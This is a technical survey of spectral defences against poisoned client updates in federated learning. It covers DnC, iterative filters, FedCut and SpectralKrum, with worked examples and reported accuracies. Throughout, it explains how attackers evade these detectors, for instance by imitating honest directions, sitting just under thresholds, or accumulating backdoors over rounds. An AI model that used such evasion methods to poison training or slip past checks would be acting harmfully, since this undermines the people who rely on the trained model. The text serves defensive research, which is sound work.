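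Clients in one round can have different leading directions even when updates have low rank over time. Liu trained ViT-Tiny, a small image model, on unevenly divided CIFAR-100 data, and let each client choose the leading directions of its own gradients. The clients chose different ones, which Liu calls subspace fragmentation. If N clients each send a rank-r change to a weight matrix, the average can have rank up to Nr. *Three-Pronged Spectral Control for Federated Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that updates from 20 clients on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.3 contained a long tail of weak directions specific to individual clients. An honest spectrum may therefore contain a few strong shared directions and many weaker ones that belong to single clients.

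### How the spectrum changes as α falls

When clients differ only in their class proportions, client i's expected gradient is the sum of pᵢ꜀g꜀ over the classes, where pᵢ꜀ is the share of class c in its data and g꜀ is the average gradient on examples of that class. This gradient deviates from the honest mean by the sum of (pᵢ꜀ − p̄꜀)g꜀, where p̄꜀ is the average share of class c. Because each client's shares add up to one, these deviations span at most C − 1 dimensions with C classes. With ten classes, class skew can therefore produce up to nine spikes in a round where each client sends a single gradient, however many weights the model has.

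Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, derived a similar relation for longer local training. They looked at the biases of the output layer, which are ten numbers in a ten-class model. The expected change in the bias for class c is

ηR(p꜀E − e꜀),

where η is the learning rate, R is the number of passes through the data, e꜀ is the average probability the model wrongly gives to class c, and E is the sum of the e꜀ over all classes. The change is linear in the client's class shares, so the spectrum of the bias updates follows that of the shares.

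The Dirichlet split of Hsu and colleagues divides α among ten classes, so the covariance matrix of the class shares has nine equal eigenvalues of 0.1/(α + 1). These are about 0.009 at α = 10, 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.09 at α = 0.1. Lowering α further changes little, because no eigenvalue can exceed 0.1. The spikes from honest clients in the biases are these eigenvalues times (ηRE)². E is 1 in an untrained model and falls towards zero as the loss does, so the same clients produce smaller spikes later in training, and a threshold set in the first rounds would become too high.

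Chen and Vikalo also measured whole gradients. They gave 250 clients data drawn with values of α from 0.01 to 50, and recorded the squared distance between each client's gradient and the gradient on all clients' combined data. The distances grew as the clients' classes became less balanced. On CIFAR-10, the two curves enclosing 95% of the measurements were at about 0.05 and 0.06 for balanced clients, and about 0.20 and 0.36 for single-class clients. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the upper curve rose from 0.01 to about 0.13. A single bound for all clients must therefore be loose enough to include the most skewed ones, which leaves a lot of room for an attacker who imitates them.

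These distances contribute to the honest spread ζ², but they do not show how much of it falls in the top direction. That depends on which clients share classes. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) found that clients' output layers were more alike when the clients shared more labels. At α = 0.05, the clients in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) held only two or three of the ten classes. If many clients hold the same two classes, their updates form a tight group and one spike stands above the other eight.

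The same value of α can produce different honest variation on different datasets. In *Q-LocalAdam*, the most common class made up only 10.4% of a typical client's data at α = 0.1 on CIFAR-100, and the dataset's hundred classes can produce up to 99 class spikes.

### Honest groups and the choice of expectation

Class proportions are only one source of spikes. A group of honest clients whose mean update differs from the others' adds variance by the same formula as a group of attackers. If ten of fifty hospitals use a different scanner and their mean update is at a distance of 10 from the rest, they add exactly as much variance as ten attackers with a shift of 10. If the noise is also the same, the expected covariance matrix is the same, and no threshold on the eigenvalues can distinguish the hospitals from the attackers.

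Differences between honest clients can also be larger than those caused by faults. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) divided CIFAR-10 among four clients and compared the average positions of their data along the top two principal components. The largest distance between two clients was 0.577 with randomly divided data, 7.435 when one client's data was corrupted, and 15.060 when the clients honestly held images with different features. These distances are between data rather than updates, but a rule that flagged large distances would have flagged the honest clients more strongly than the corrupted one.

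How the operator should model honest variation depends on what it knows about the clients. If they hold random shares of one shuffled dataset and train for the same number of steps, the operator can justify expecting a noise spectrum. It should measure that spectrum on similar data, because real gradients follow power laws that rule out the simple Marchenko-Pastur edges. If the clients differ mainly in their proportions of C classes, a spiked model with up to C − 1 spikes from honest clients is reasonable, though it gives no protection against attackers who stay within the class directions. An institutional federation can estimate a bound on honest variation from rounds with audited members, and should repeat the estimate as training proceeds.

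Fine-tuning a large language model may allow a more specific expectation. In LoRA, each client's change to a weight matrix is a product BA of two thin matrices, so it has low rank. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) assumes that honest clients have nearly the same row space for A but may have quite different B. It uses differences between pairs of clients' models to identify contaminated clients, which depart from the shared space. Honest clients can therefore vary widely within that space. The method accurately detected a contaminated client in a small text-copying task. The operator would have to measure whether real clients share such a space, given the fragmentation that Liu found in image models.

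In an open federation of phones, the server usually does not know how many honest groups there are or how far apart they are, and has no audited clients to learn from, so any numerical threshold it chooses is a guess about its users' data.

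## Scoring clients along the direction of greatest variance

The simplest spectral detector finds the direction in which the updates vary most and flags the clients farthest from the mean along it. In a round of ten clients, for example, eight honest clients might send (1, 0) or (−1, 0), four of each, while two attackers both send (0, 3). The mean of all ten is (0, 0.6). The variance is 0.8 along the first coordinate and 1.44 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated, so the top eigenvector points along the second coordinate. A client's score is its squared distance from the mean in that direction. Each attacker scores (3 − 0.6)² = 5.76 and each honest client scores 0.6² = 0.36. Dropping the two highest scorers removes both attackers, and the average of the rest is the honest mean, (0, 0).

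Now suppose the honest clients' data differ more, so that they send (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The attackers still add a variance of 1.44 along the second coordinate, but the variance along the first is now 3.2. The top eigenvector therefore points along the first coordinate, where honest clients score 4 and attackers score 0, and the detector drops two honest clients. The resulting average is 0.75 from the honest mean if the dropped clients came from opposite sides and 0.90 if they came from the same side, compared with 0.6 without a detector. The eigenvector switches direction once the honest clients are about 1.34 from their mean, since 0.8 × 1.34² ≈ 1.44.

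The attackers would still be obvious on a plot of the second round, because every honest client's second coordinate is zero. A server that examined the second eigenvector would find them, but it would first have to determine that a variance of 3.2 along the top eigenvector was normal.

### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr brought this kind of scoring to federated learning in 2021 with Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), which they adapted from methods for finding poisoned examples in centrally stored training data. The server needs an assumed number of attackers m, a filtering fraction c, and a number b of coordinates to sample. It then does the following:

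1. Pick b of the d coordinates at random and keep only those entries of each update.
2. Subtract the mean of the shortened updates from each of them, which gives an n × b matrix.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the top eigenvector of the shortened updates' covariance matrix.
4. Score each client by the squared distance of its shortened update from the mean along v.
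5. Keep the n − c·m clients with the lowest scores.
6. Repeat with new random coordinates as often as desired, then average the full updates of the clients that survived every repeat.

DnC ranks clients but has no threshold, so it drops at least c·m of them in every round, even when all are honest. Repeating the scoring on a new sample of coordinates can drop more clients, but it may also expose an attacker whose deviation lies outside the first sample. With 50 clients, m = 10 and c = 1, three repeats drop between 10 and 30 clients.

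### How DnC performed

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC with 20% attackers on four datasets, three of them with IID data. On those three they used one repeat, 10,000 coordinates and c = 1, so the server dropped exactly as many clients as there were attackers, and the last step of the algorithm had no effect. They recorded the model's highest accuracy at any point in training.

On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an image classifier, accuracy was 67.6% without an attack. With DnC, it fell to 61.5% under the most damaging attack, which was designed specifically against DnC. With the best earlier robust rule, it fell to 30.8% under the attack that damaged that rule most. With a larger network, VGG11, the two accuracies under attack were 69.2% and 43.0%. DnC's advantage was smaller on the other two datasets. On MNIST, DnC lost 1.9 points and the best earlier rule lost 2.5, and on Purchase, a set of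 shopping records, they lost 1.8 and 3.4.

Accuracy fell little even when DnC failed to detect the attackers. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, DnC removed the attackers effectively in every attack except the one designed against it, which evaded detection only by keeping its updates close to the honest mean. On MNIST, two other attacks escaped detection with similarly small shifts. Another partly escaped with a large shift but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suspect that it pushed the model in a direction that did little harm.

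DnC's results on FEMNIST are much worse. The server picked 60 of the 3,400 writers in each round, and DnC reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack. Attackers who knew every honest update reduced this to 7.3%, using updates that stayed within the range of distances found among honest clients. The same attack reduced the accuracy of the trimmed mean, which ignores the spectrum and simply discards the highest and lowest values of each coordinate, only from 86.7% to 59.9%.

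Shejwalkar and Houmansadr acknowledge that DnC cannot reliably pick out malicious updates on FEMNIST, because honest updates there do not point in a single direction. Tripathi and colleagues later made the related criticism that spectral methods in general remain vulnerable to attackers who keep their updates within the directions that honest clients already use.

Attackers who had to estimate the honest updates from their own data did less damage on FEMNIST, and DnC kept at least 73.9% accuracy. The paper gives a minimum of 66.4% for Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, but one attack in the paper's results reduced Krum's accuracy to 61.3%. DnC's advantage on uneven data therefore depends on how much the attackers know, which a server cannot check.

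They also tried resampling, which mixes updates before the check to make honest ones more alike. Against the less informed attackers, this raised the accuracy loss from 9–13 points to 43–79 points. They attribute the increase to the mixing, which raises the number of malicious updates the server processes.

### Iterative filtering

Iterative filtering recomputes the top eigenvector after each removal and stops when the top eigenvalue falls below a bound on what honest clients could produce. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) gives a standard version, which it credits to work in robust statistics from 2017 and 2018. Every client starts with a weight cᵢ of 1. In each pass, the server computes the weighted mean μ and the weighted covariance matrix, and finds the top eigenvector v. If the top eigenvalue is below the bound, it returns μ. Otherwise it gives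 each client the score τᵢ = ⟨v, xᵢ − μ⟩² and changes the weights to

cᵢ ← cᵢ(1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ),

where τₘₐₓ is the highest score. The highest scorer loses all its weight, and a client with a quarter of that score loses a quarter of its weight. (The paper's pseudocode prints the stopping test the wrong way round, so a literal copy would stop exactly when the variance was too high.)

In the first ten-client round, the attackers' weights fall to 0 and the honest clients' weights fall to 1 − 0.36/5.76 = 0.9375. On the next pass, the mean is (0, 0) and the top eigenvalue is 1, which is the honest clients' variance. The filter then stops if its bound is above 1.

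The method works because each group loses weight in proportion to its contribution to the variance along v. In the first pass, the two attackers contribute 11.52 of the 14.4 units of squared distance, so together they lose four times as much weight as the eight honest clients combined. As long as the attackers contribute more than half of the variance, each pass removes more of their weight than of the honest clients'. The bound should stop the filter before the attackers' share falls to half.

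A low top eigenvalue also limits the harm from any attackers who remain. To move the average by δ, a share ε of the clients must shift by Δ = δ/ε, which adds a variance of

ε(1 − ε)Δ² = (1 − ε)δ²/ε.

Attackers who move the average by 1 add 4 to the variance if they are 20% of clients and 19 if they are 5%, because a smaller group has to move farther out to have the same effect. If the top eigenvalue is at most B, the remaining attackers can move the average by at most √(εB/(1 − ε)), which is half of √B when ε = 0.2.

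Some versions remove clients outright. In the one Lee and colleagues describe, the server removes each client with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along v, so it always removes the farthest client. They report that implementations set the bound at about 4.5 to 9 times the top eigenvalue measured on separate clean updates. This margin protects honest clients from removal but also lets attackers deviate further without being removed.

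Too low a bound can do more harm than having no filter. The second ten-client round, with honest clients at (±2, 0), shows this for a filter that removes the highest scorer in each pass. The honest variance is 4. With a bound of 4, the server accepts the observed eigenvalue of 3.2 and returns the plain average, which is 0.6 from the honest mean. With a bound of 1, which was right for the first round, the filter first removes an honest client. This moves the mean towards the opposite side and raises the scores of the remaining clients on the removed client's side. The filter then removes two more of those clients, one attacker, the last client on that side and the other attacker, in that order. The four remaining updates are identical, and their average is 2 from the honest mean.

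### Filtering clients with different data

Earlier guarantees for Byzantine-resilient training mostly assumed that all clients had the same data or drew it from one distribution. In 2020, Data and Diggavi extended these guarantees to clients with arbitrary datasets, provided that the squared distance between each client's full gradient and the average gradient over all clients is at most κ².

A filter by Steinhardt and colleagues scores clients slightly differently. The server tries to reconstruct each update as a weighted average of all the updates, with a cap on the weight of any single update. When the filter is set to tolerate a quarter of the clients being Byzantine, the cap forces every reconstruction to draw on at least 63% of the updates. An honest update is close to the mean of the large honest group, so its reconstruction is fairly accurate. There are too few attackers for their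 updates to be reconstructed from one another. The server finds the direction in which the reconstruction errors are largest, lowers clients' weights according to their squared errors along it, and discards any client whose weight falls below one half. But the cap would also produce large errors for a small group of honest clients with unusual data.

The filter stops once the weighted sum of the scores is at most 4nσ₀², where σ₀² is a bound on honest variance in any direction. Data and Diggavi proved that, with a certain probability, a large enough set of honest updates satisfies this bound with

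σ₀² = (24σ²/(bε′)) · (1 + d/((1 − ε − ε′)n)) + 16κ².

Here σ² bounds the sampling noise of a single example's gradient, b is the batch size, and ε′ is a safety margin. If ε + ε′ is at most 1/4, the filter's output is within a constant times σ₀√(ε + ε′) of the mean of this honest set. The paper attributes the 1/4 limit to the filter itself, so a better filter could raise it.

Larger batches reduce the first term of σ₀² but not 16κ². Even if every client uses all its data, which removes sampling noise, the bound on the final training error still contains 6κ² plus a term proportional to εκ². For a neural network, this error is the average squared length of the gradient over the course of training. It would approach zero if training settled at a point where small changes to the model no longer reduced the loss, but the theorem cannot guarantee that the error approaches zero when κ² is above zero.

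The guarantee with sampling noise is weak for a typical institutional federation. With 50 clients, 25 million weights, ε = 0.2 and ε′ = 0.05, the first term is about 320 million times σ²/b. If σ² and κ² were equal, each client would need batches of about 20 million examples to reduce this term to 16κ². The theorem also allows a failure probability of exp(−ε′²(1 − ε)n/16) in each round, which is 99.4% for 50 clients and about 4 in a million for 100,000. But when clients use all their data, the guarantee holds with certainty for any number of clients, as long as at most a quarter are Byzantine. In both versions, the server needs a value for κ² to determine when to stop.

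Longer local training weakens the guarantee. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) applies the same filter to clients that take H training steps between uploads, and the heterogeneity term grows to the order of Hκ². It also lets the server sample K clients in each round, of whom at most a quarter may be Byzantine. Guaranteeing this for every possible sample requires fewer than K/4 Byzantine clients in the whole federation. If the server samples 100 of 10,000 clients, the limit is under 0.25% of all clients, although a random sample is very unlikely to include every Byzantine client.

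### Filters that need no variance bound

Later filters replace the bound on honest variance with a rule that the server can apply without clean data. The 2025 filter by Allouah and colleagues requires only an upper limit f on the number of attackers, with f < n/2. It reduces weights by the same formula as the standard filter until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then returns the weighted mean from the pass with the smallest top eigenvalue.

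This works because in at least one pass the honest clients must contribute at least half of the variance. If the attackers contributed more than half in every pass, they would always lose more weight than the honest clients. But they started with at most f units of weight, so they would run out before the total loss reached 2f. In a pass where the honest clients contribute at least half of the variance, the top eigenvalue cannot be much larger than the variation among honest clients can explain.

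Allouah and colleagues proved that the squared error of the result is at most

(6f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² · λ₁.

With 100 clients, the factor multiplying λ₁ is about 0.35 for 5 attackers, 2.7 for 20 and 36 for 40. It is zero with no attackers, whereas Data and Diggavi's 6κ² term remains however few attackers there are. The product of the factor and λ₁ also depends on the variance among honest clients in a single direction, which can be much smaller than the squared distance of the most unusual client.

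In the second ten-client round, all eight honest clients lose their entire weight in the first pass. The filter then stops and returns the plain average it had recorded before changing the weights. It fails to detect the attackers, but the result is no worse than it would be without the filter.

Allouah and colleagues tested the filter on Dirichlet-split data with noise added for privacy. Five of 15 clients were malicious on MNIST at α = 1, and 3 of 13 on Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.1. Accuracy was about 90% when the attackers trained on wrong labels, almost the same as without attackers, and close to 80% when they sent reversed updates. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did much worse, particularly with wrong labels, where the best of the three barely exceeded 50%. These results are encouraging for uneven data, but they come from small image tasks and measure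 the model's accuracy rather than how many attackers the filter found.

Lee and colleagues object to fixed thresholds because attackers can place their updates just below them. Their method, RandEigen, stops removing clients when the top eigenvalue changes by no more than 0.001% between passes, after 2nε passes, or when at most (1 − 5ε)n clients remain. The last rule protects honest clients only if ε is small, since 1 − 5ε is zero at ε = 0.2. Their proof covers ε up to one twelfth, where it bounds the error at about 116 times √λ₁. This bound does not grow with the number of weights, but it is too loose to predict how the method will perform.

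In practice, RandEigen did far better than that limit suggests. With 20% attackers on MNIST, an attack aimed at filters with known thresholds reduced model accuracy to 9.8% under an earlier iterative filter, compared with 93.4% under RandEigen. The earlier filter processed updates in blocks of 1,000 coordinates, which weakens its guarantee. RandEigen changed both the blocks and the stopping rule, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. Results were similar up to ε = 0.33, but above that either accuracy dropped sharply or the model picked up hidden malicious behaviour.

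### One pass or several

DnC takes less computation than an iterative filter and does not require the honest variance, but it can miss attackers who split into groups that send updates in different directions. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers, and honest clients have a variance of 1 in each of a few directions. Twelve attackers send the same update at a distance of 10 from the honest mean, and the other eight send one at a distance of 5 in a perpendicular direction. The larger group determines the top eigenvector. Along it, the smaller group's projections are similar to those of honest clients, so DnC with m = 20 drops the twelve attackers and the eight honest clients farthest out. The remaining eight attackers make up a tenth of the remaining clients and move the average by 0.5. Repeating DnC with other coordinates usually finds the same top direction. An iterative filter that had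 removed the first twelve attackers would recompute the spectrum and find a variance of about 3 in the direction of the other eight, compared with about 1 elsewhere.

DnC also depends more directly on the assumed number of attackers, m. If m is 20 and nobody is attacking, it drops 20 honest clients in every round. If m is too low, some attackers remain even when they have the highest scores. When the server samples clients, the number of attackers can change from round to round. If 10 of 50 clients are attackers and the server picks 10 at random, the sample contains two attackers on average, but exactly two in only 34% of rounds and more than two in 31%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC on CIFAR-10 with this kind of sampling, and the most damaging attack lowered its accuracy by only 4.1 points. However, their clients had IID data, so dropping an honest client did little harm.

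An iterative filter with a suitable variance bound can keep every client when there is no attack. Versions without one still discard some honest updates, though Lee and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of at most 2 points for RandEigen with no attackers. A filter with a measured bound is therefore a better choice than DnC for a federation with uneven data and some audited members. If only an upper limit on the number of attackers is known, the filter by Allouah and colleagues requires fewer assumptions. DnC is more suitable when clients have similar data and the operator has a good estimate of how many are malicious.

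None of these filters fixes the problem in the second ten-client round, where ordinary differences between honest clients determine the direction of the search. SPECTRE first estimates the honest covariance from the contaminated data and rescales every direction by it. If the honest variance were 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second, the honest clients at (±2, 0) would be one standard deviation out and the attackers at (0, 3) would be six. A few dozen clients are too few to estimate the covariance of millions of weights, so *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* has clients send averages of the features that the network computes from their examples, and applies SPECTRE to the top few directions of those averages. Its proof assumes that all honest averages come from one Gaussian distribution, which would not hold for clients with distinct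 kinds of data.

The same paper found that better scoring within a round did not stop backdoor attacks, which train a model to misclassify any input containing a hidden trigger, such as a small white square. In experiments on handwritten digits, the defences it compared, including two versions of SPECTRE, slowed the attack by removing many of the malicious updates. But a few got through in each round, and their effects accumulated until the backdoor worked almost every time against all of these defences.

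## Scoring clients against each other and against past rounds

A server can group clients by how similar their updates are, or compare new updates with those from earlier rounds, instead of relying on the top direction of a single round. Using several rounds averages out sampling noise but, like using larger batches, doesn't remove the differences caused by clients' data. These methods therefore still have to separate attackers from honest clients whose updates are unusual in every round.

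### Cutting a graph of clients

*FedCut* (2022) treats detection as a search for communities in a network. Each client is a node, and the link between two clients is stronger when their updates are more alike. Attackers who work together tend to send similar updates round after round, so they should form a tightly linked community. The server looks for communities as follows:

1. Give each pair of clients a similarity Aᵢⱼ, which is 1 for identical updates and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A standard choice is exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2s²)), where s sets how fast it falls.
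2. Average the similarity matrices over the rounds so far.
3. Divide each entry Aᵢⱼ by √(wᵢwⱼ), where wᵢ is the sum of row i. This keeps clients with many close neighbours from dominating the result.
4. List the eigenvalues of this normalised matrix from largest to smallest and find the biggest drop between neighbours in the list. If it comes after the c-th eigenvalue, divide the clients into c groups.
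5. Describe each client by its entries in the top c eigenvectors, and group clients whose entries are close.
6. Treat the largest group as honest.

The position of the biggest drop, or eigengap, gives the number of groups. When c groups have no links between them, the normalised matrix splits into c separate blocks, each with a top eigenvalue of exactly 1. Weak links pull all but one of these eigenvalues slightly below 1, while the matrix's other eigenvalues stay small as long as the groups are tight, so the biggest drop comes after the c-th eigenvalue.

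Suppose seven of ten clients are honest and have a similarity of 0.6 with one another. The other three are attackers that send identical updates, and the similarity between any honest client and any attacker is 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.75, six values of about 0.08, and two zeros. The biggest drop comes after the second eigenvalue, so the server makes two groups and keeps the seven honest clients.

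The links between the two groups make up 6% of the honest clients' total similarity and 19% of the attackers'. These shares add up to 0.25, which is also 1 minus the second eigenvalue. A normalised cut is the division that minimises this sum. Checking every division would take too long, so the server uses the eigenvectors to approximate the best one.

*FedCut* makes an exception for attackers who all copy one honest client. If 30 of 100 clients copy the same honest update and the other 69 honest clients all differ from one another, the server finds one group of 31 and 69 groups of one. The largest group contains all the attackers. So when there are more than half as many groups as clients, *FedCut* treats the unusually coherent group as colluders.

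*FedCut* reports average model accuracy 2.1% to 16.5% better than that of earlier robust methods, and worst-case accuracy 17.6% to 69.5% better. The tests with 100 clients included 30 attackers at non-IID settings of 0.5 and 0.1, while those on CIFAR-10 used 30 clients and 6 attackers. The larger worst-case gains suggest that the method's main benefit is avoiding collapse under particular attacks. These figures don't measure how accurately the cut identified attackers.

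### When honest clients form tight groups

The cut can separate attackers perfectly and still leave the server with a poor average. In the second ten-client round of the previous section, four honest clients send (2, 0), four send (−2, 0) and two attackers send (0, 3). With s = 1, the server finds three groups, of four, four and two. The average of either larger group is 2 from the honest mean, while a plain average of all ten clients is only 0.6 from it. The exception for copied updates does not apply, because the number of groups is less than half the number of clients. With s = 10, all ten clients look alike and the server finds only one group.

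Stronger heterogeneity can make the attackers the largest group. Suppose 70 of 100 clients are honest, and each honest client holds mostly one of ten classes, with seven clients per class. If the other 30 send similar updates, the server finds eleven groups and keeps the largest, which is the 30 attackers.

Averaging the similarities over rounds helps when honest clients resemble each other by chance, but not when they have similar data, because then they resemble each other in every round. Averaging also requires the same pairs of clients to be sampled together often. If the server samples 10 of 100 clients each round, a given pair appears together only about once every 110 rounds.

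Other grouping methods use different signs to decide which group to distrust. *EnCAgg* (2026) starts from a few clients that the server knows to be honest. It measures the distance between every pair of them and uses one of the smaller distances as the radius for DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying close together and leaves out isolated ones. With ten trusted clients there are 45 distances, and a setting of 0.2 would pick the ninth smallest. A small radius keeps attackers out of the honest group but also excludes honest clients with unusual data. *EnCAgg* justifies its radius by assuming that most honest updates are tightly clustered, but then assumes that heterogeneity makes them more dispersed than malicious ones.

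In *STAR-FL*, the server reduces each client's last-layer update to two principal components, divides the clients into two groups, and flags the group whose updates point in more similar directions, whatever its size. Since this always produces two groups, it flags some clients even when all are honest. For uneven data, the method instead chooses the number of groups with a statistical test and omits a step that discards outliers, to avoid excluding honest clients.

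Even with these changes, *STAR-FL* became less effective on more uneven data when 30% of clients were malicious. As α fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the share of test images on which the backdoor worked rose from 9.1% to 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 10.6% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to the malicious updates also becoming more diverse. But with 10% or 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked less often at α = 0.5 than at 1.0. The model also learned its main task much less well at α = 0.5, which may have weakened the backdoor.

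### A subspace learned from past rounds

SpectralKrum, the defence by Tripathi and colleagues, compares new updates with the average updates from past rounds. These averages tend to vary in relatively few directions, which span a subspace. An honest update should lie mostly within this subspace, while an attack may push the model outside it.

The server stores its last 50 combined updates, subtracts their mean, and drops the longest 10% and the shortest 10%. The top r eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the rest become the columns of a matrix U. The part of a new update x that lies outside the subspace has length

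ρ(x) = ‖x − UUᵀx‖.

Within the subspace, the server then applies the rule behind Krum, ranking clients by their total distance to their nearest neighbours and keeping the n − f − 2 with the lowest totals. With ten clients and an assumed two attackers, that leaves six. Of these, it rejects any whose ρ exceeds the 98th percentile of ρ for the stored combined updates. It averages the remaining updates and adds the result to the store.

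When the server builds the subspace from past averages, this round's attackers cannot choose the directions used to score them. But averaging cancels many differences between honest clients, so the averages mainly reflect how clients move together. An honest client with a rare class may therefore have a large component outside the subspace. The subspace still captures part of this honest variation, because each round samples different clients and the averages vary somewhat along the class directions.

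### How SpectralKrum compared with other methods

Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 divided among 100 clients at α = 0.1. They trained a small network of about 10,000 weights, using ten clients per round. In the comparison below, two of the ten were attackers. The figures are percent accuracy averaged over all training rounds, so a model that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends up equally accurate.

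| Method | No attack | Reversed updates | Wrong labels | Shift within honest range | Imitating the subspace | Slow drift | Backdoor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 | 54.7 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 55.5 | 52.4 |
| DnC with filtering | 51.6 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
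| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 47.5 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 44.8 |
| DnC with clustering | 46.5 | 19.7 | 50.4 | 47.1 | 24.7 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 39.8 |
| Bulyan | 39.0 | 41.4 | 37.3 | 41.5 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 39.5 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 26.4 |

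The overall figures come from the paper and differ slightly from the averages of some rows. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. Bulyan combines repeated Krum selection with a trimmed mean. It requires at least 4f + 3 clients for f attackers, which is eleven for two attackers, one more than the test used.

SpectralKrum's overall accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 50.9% for the better version of DnC and 53.1% for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It did worst when attackers trained on wrong labels, with 39.0% accuracy compared with 57.1% for the geometric median. Even with no attack, its accuracy was 13.3 percentage points lower than the geometric median's.

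Tripathi and colleagues explain the results by arguing that the method helps when malicious updates have a noticeable component outside the learned subspace. This can happen even when attackers try to imitate the subspace, because they estimate it imperfectly. When attackers train on wrong labels or shift their updates within the honest range, the updates stay inside the subspace, so ρ gives the server no reason to reject them. Tripathi and colleagues say the same of backdoor updates, which look like ordinary training on slightly different data.

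The table supports only part of this account. SpectralKrum beat the geometric median by ten points when attackers imitated the subspace. But it trailed DnC and Multi-Krum against that attack, although the paper says it matched or exceeded them against both imitation and slow drift. Against drift, it trailed DnC by 2.3 points and led Multi-Krum by only 0.05 points.

Multi-Krum is the most informative comparison because it uses much the same selection rule without a learned subspace. It did better than SpectralKrum in every column except slow drift, where they were practically equal. The results give no evidence that learning the subspace improved accuracy. Learning the subspace also slowed the server, which took about 1.3 seconds per round compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum.

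The geometric median's lead may come more from keeping all the honest clients than from resisting attackers. At α = 0.1 most clients hold only a few classes, so a server that discards four of ten clients may lose some classes for that round. In the no-attack column, the two best methods are the geometric median and the trimmed mean, neither of which discards whole clients. The coordinate-wise median doesn't discard whole clients either, but it does worse, probably because it neglects rare classes, as it did on MNIST.

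### The threshold and the rank

SpectralKrum could reject honest clients because the server sets its threshold from combined updates but applies it to individual ones, which vary more. Suppose honest clients' deviations outside the subspace are independent and each has length 1. The average of six such deviations has a length of about 1/√6, or 0.41, so a threshold near 0.41 would reject nearly every honest client.

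If no client passes, the pseudocode keeps only the one with the smallest ρ, so the server updates the model from a single client in that round. That client's update then enters the store, and because it varies as much as any single update, it can raise later thresholds. The server may therefore alternate between averaging several clients and using only one. This would be consistent with the 44.5% accuracy with no attack, which lies between Krum's 26.8% and Multi-Krum's 51.7%.

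The choice of rank makes the problem worse. The default is r = 50, but trimming a store of 50 combined updates by 10% at each end leaves 40, which span at most 40 directions. The paper says the server should use the coordinate-wise median whenever r exceeds the available rank. If the code did this, the default method would always be the coordinate-wise median. But the two methods' results differ by up to 14 points, so the code probably reduced the rank instead.

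With the rank reduced to the maximum available, the subspace would fit all 40 retained updates exactly, apart from a constant offset due to centring, so they would all have the same ρ. The 98th percentile over the full store would then depend mainly on the ten updates that the server had trimmed for being unusually long or short. A higher percentile raises the threshold and lets more updates through, so the paper is also wrong to say that it makes the check stricter.

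A server could avoid both problems with little extra storage. It could record ρ for each individual update it accepts, which takes one number per client per round, and set the threshold from those numbers. It should measure each ρ against a subspace fitted without that round's updates, and use a rank well below the number of stored updates. The method would still depend on the server's earlier decisions about which clients to accept.

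Those earlier decisions are less reliable when the server samples few clients. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that the attacker fraction varies more from round to round when samples are smaller, and examines how the resulting exposure builds up over training. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server samples ten, about 11% of rounds contain four or more attackers. A store covering 50 rounds would almost certainly include at least one such round. The paper distinguishes exceeding a method's limit from a failure of training, and a single contaminated entry among 50 might do little harm. Attackers who shift the average slightly in many rounds could change the subspace more.

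### Following each client over time

A server that can recognise returning clients can keep a separate record for each and see which have repeatedly looked suspicious, which stored combined updates do not show. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) does this with a detector called FedMAST, which combines spectral features with measures such as an update's length, its direction and how its changes are divided among layers.

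FedMAST's spectral features come from one client's update at a time, rather than from the covariance matrix of all the updates. A client's changes to a layer form a matrix, whose singular values show how strongly the changes act along different perpendicular directions. If σ₁ is the largest singular value and pⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of them all, the server computes

the top share, p₁, and the entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

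Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a top share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while three equal values give a top share of 0.33 and an entropy of 1.10. Entropy is therefore high when a client's changes are spread evenly over many directions.

The server measures both features in three parts of the network, compares each with the round's median and divides by a robust measure of spread. It subtracts the average top-share result from the average entropy result to get a score s for that appearance. After the client's first appearance, it updates a running score D by

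D ← 0.7D + 0.3s.

If the noise in s is independent between appearances, the running score eventually has 42% of the standard deviation of a single score. A small deviation that always has the same sign keeps its full size. Once a client has appeared five times, the server flags it if its D is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile among clients with at least five appearances.

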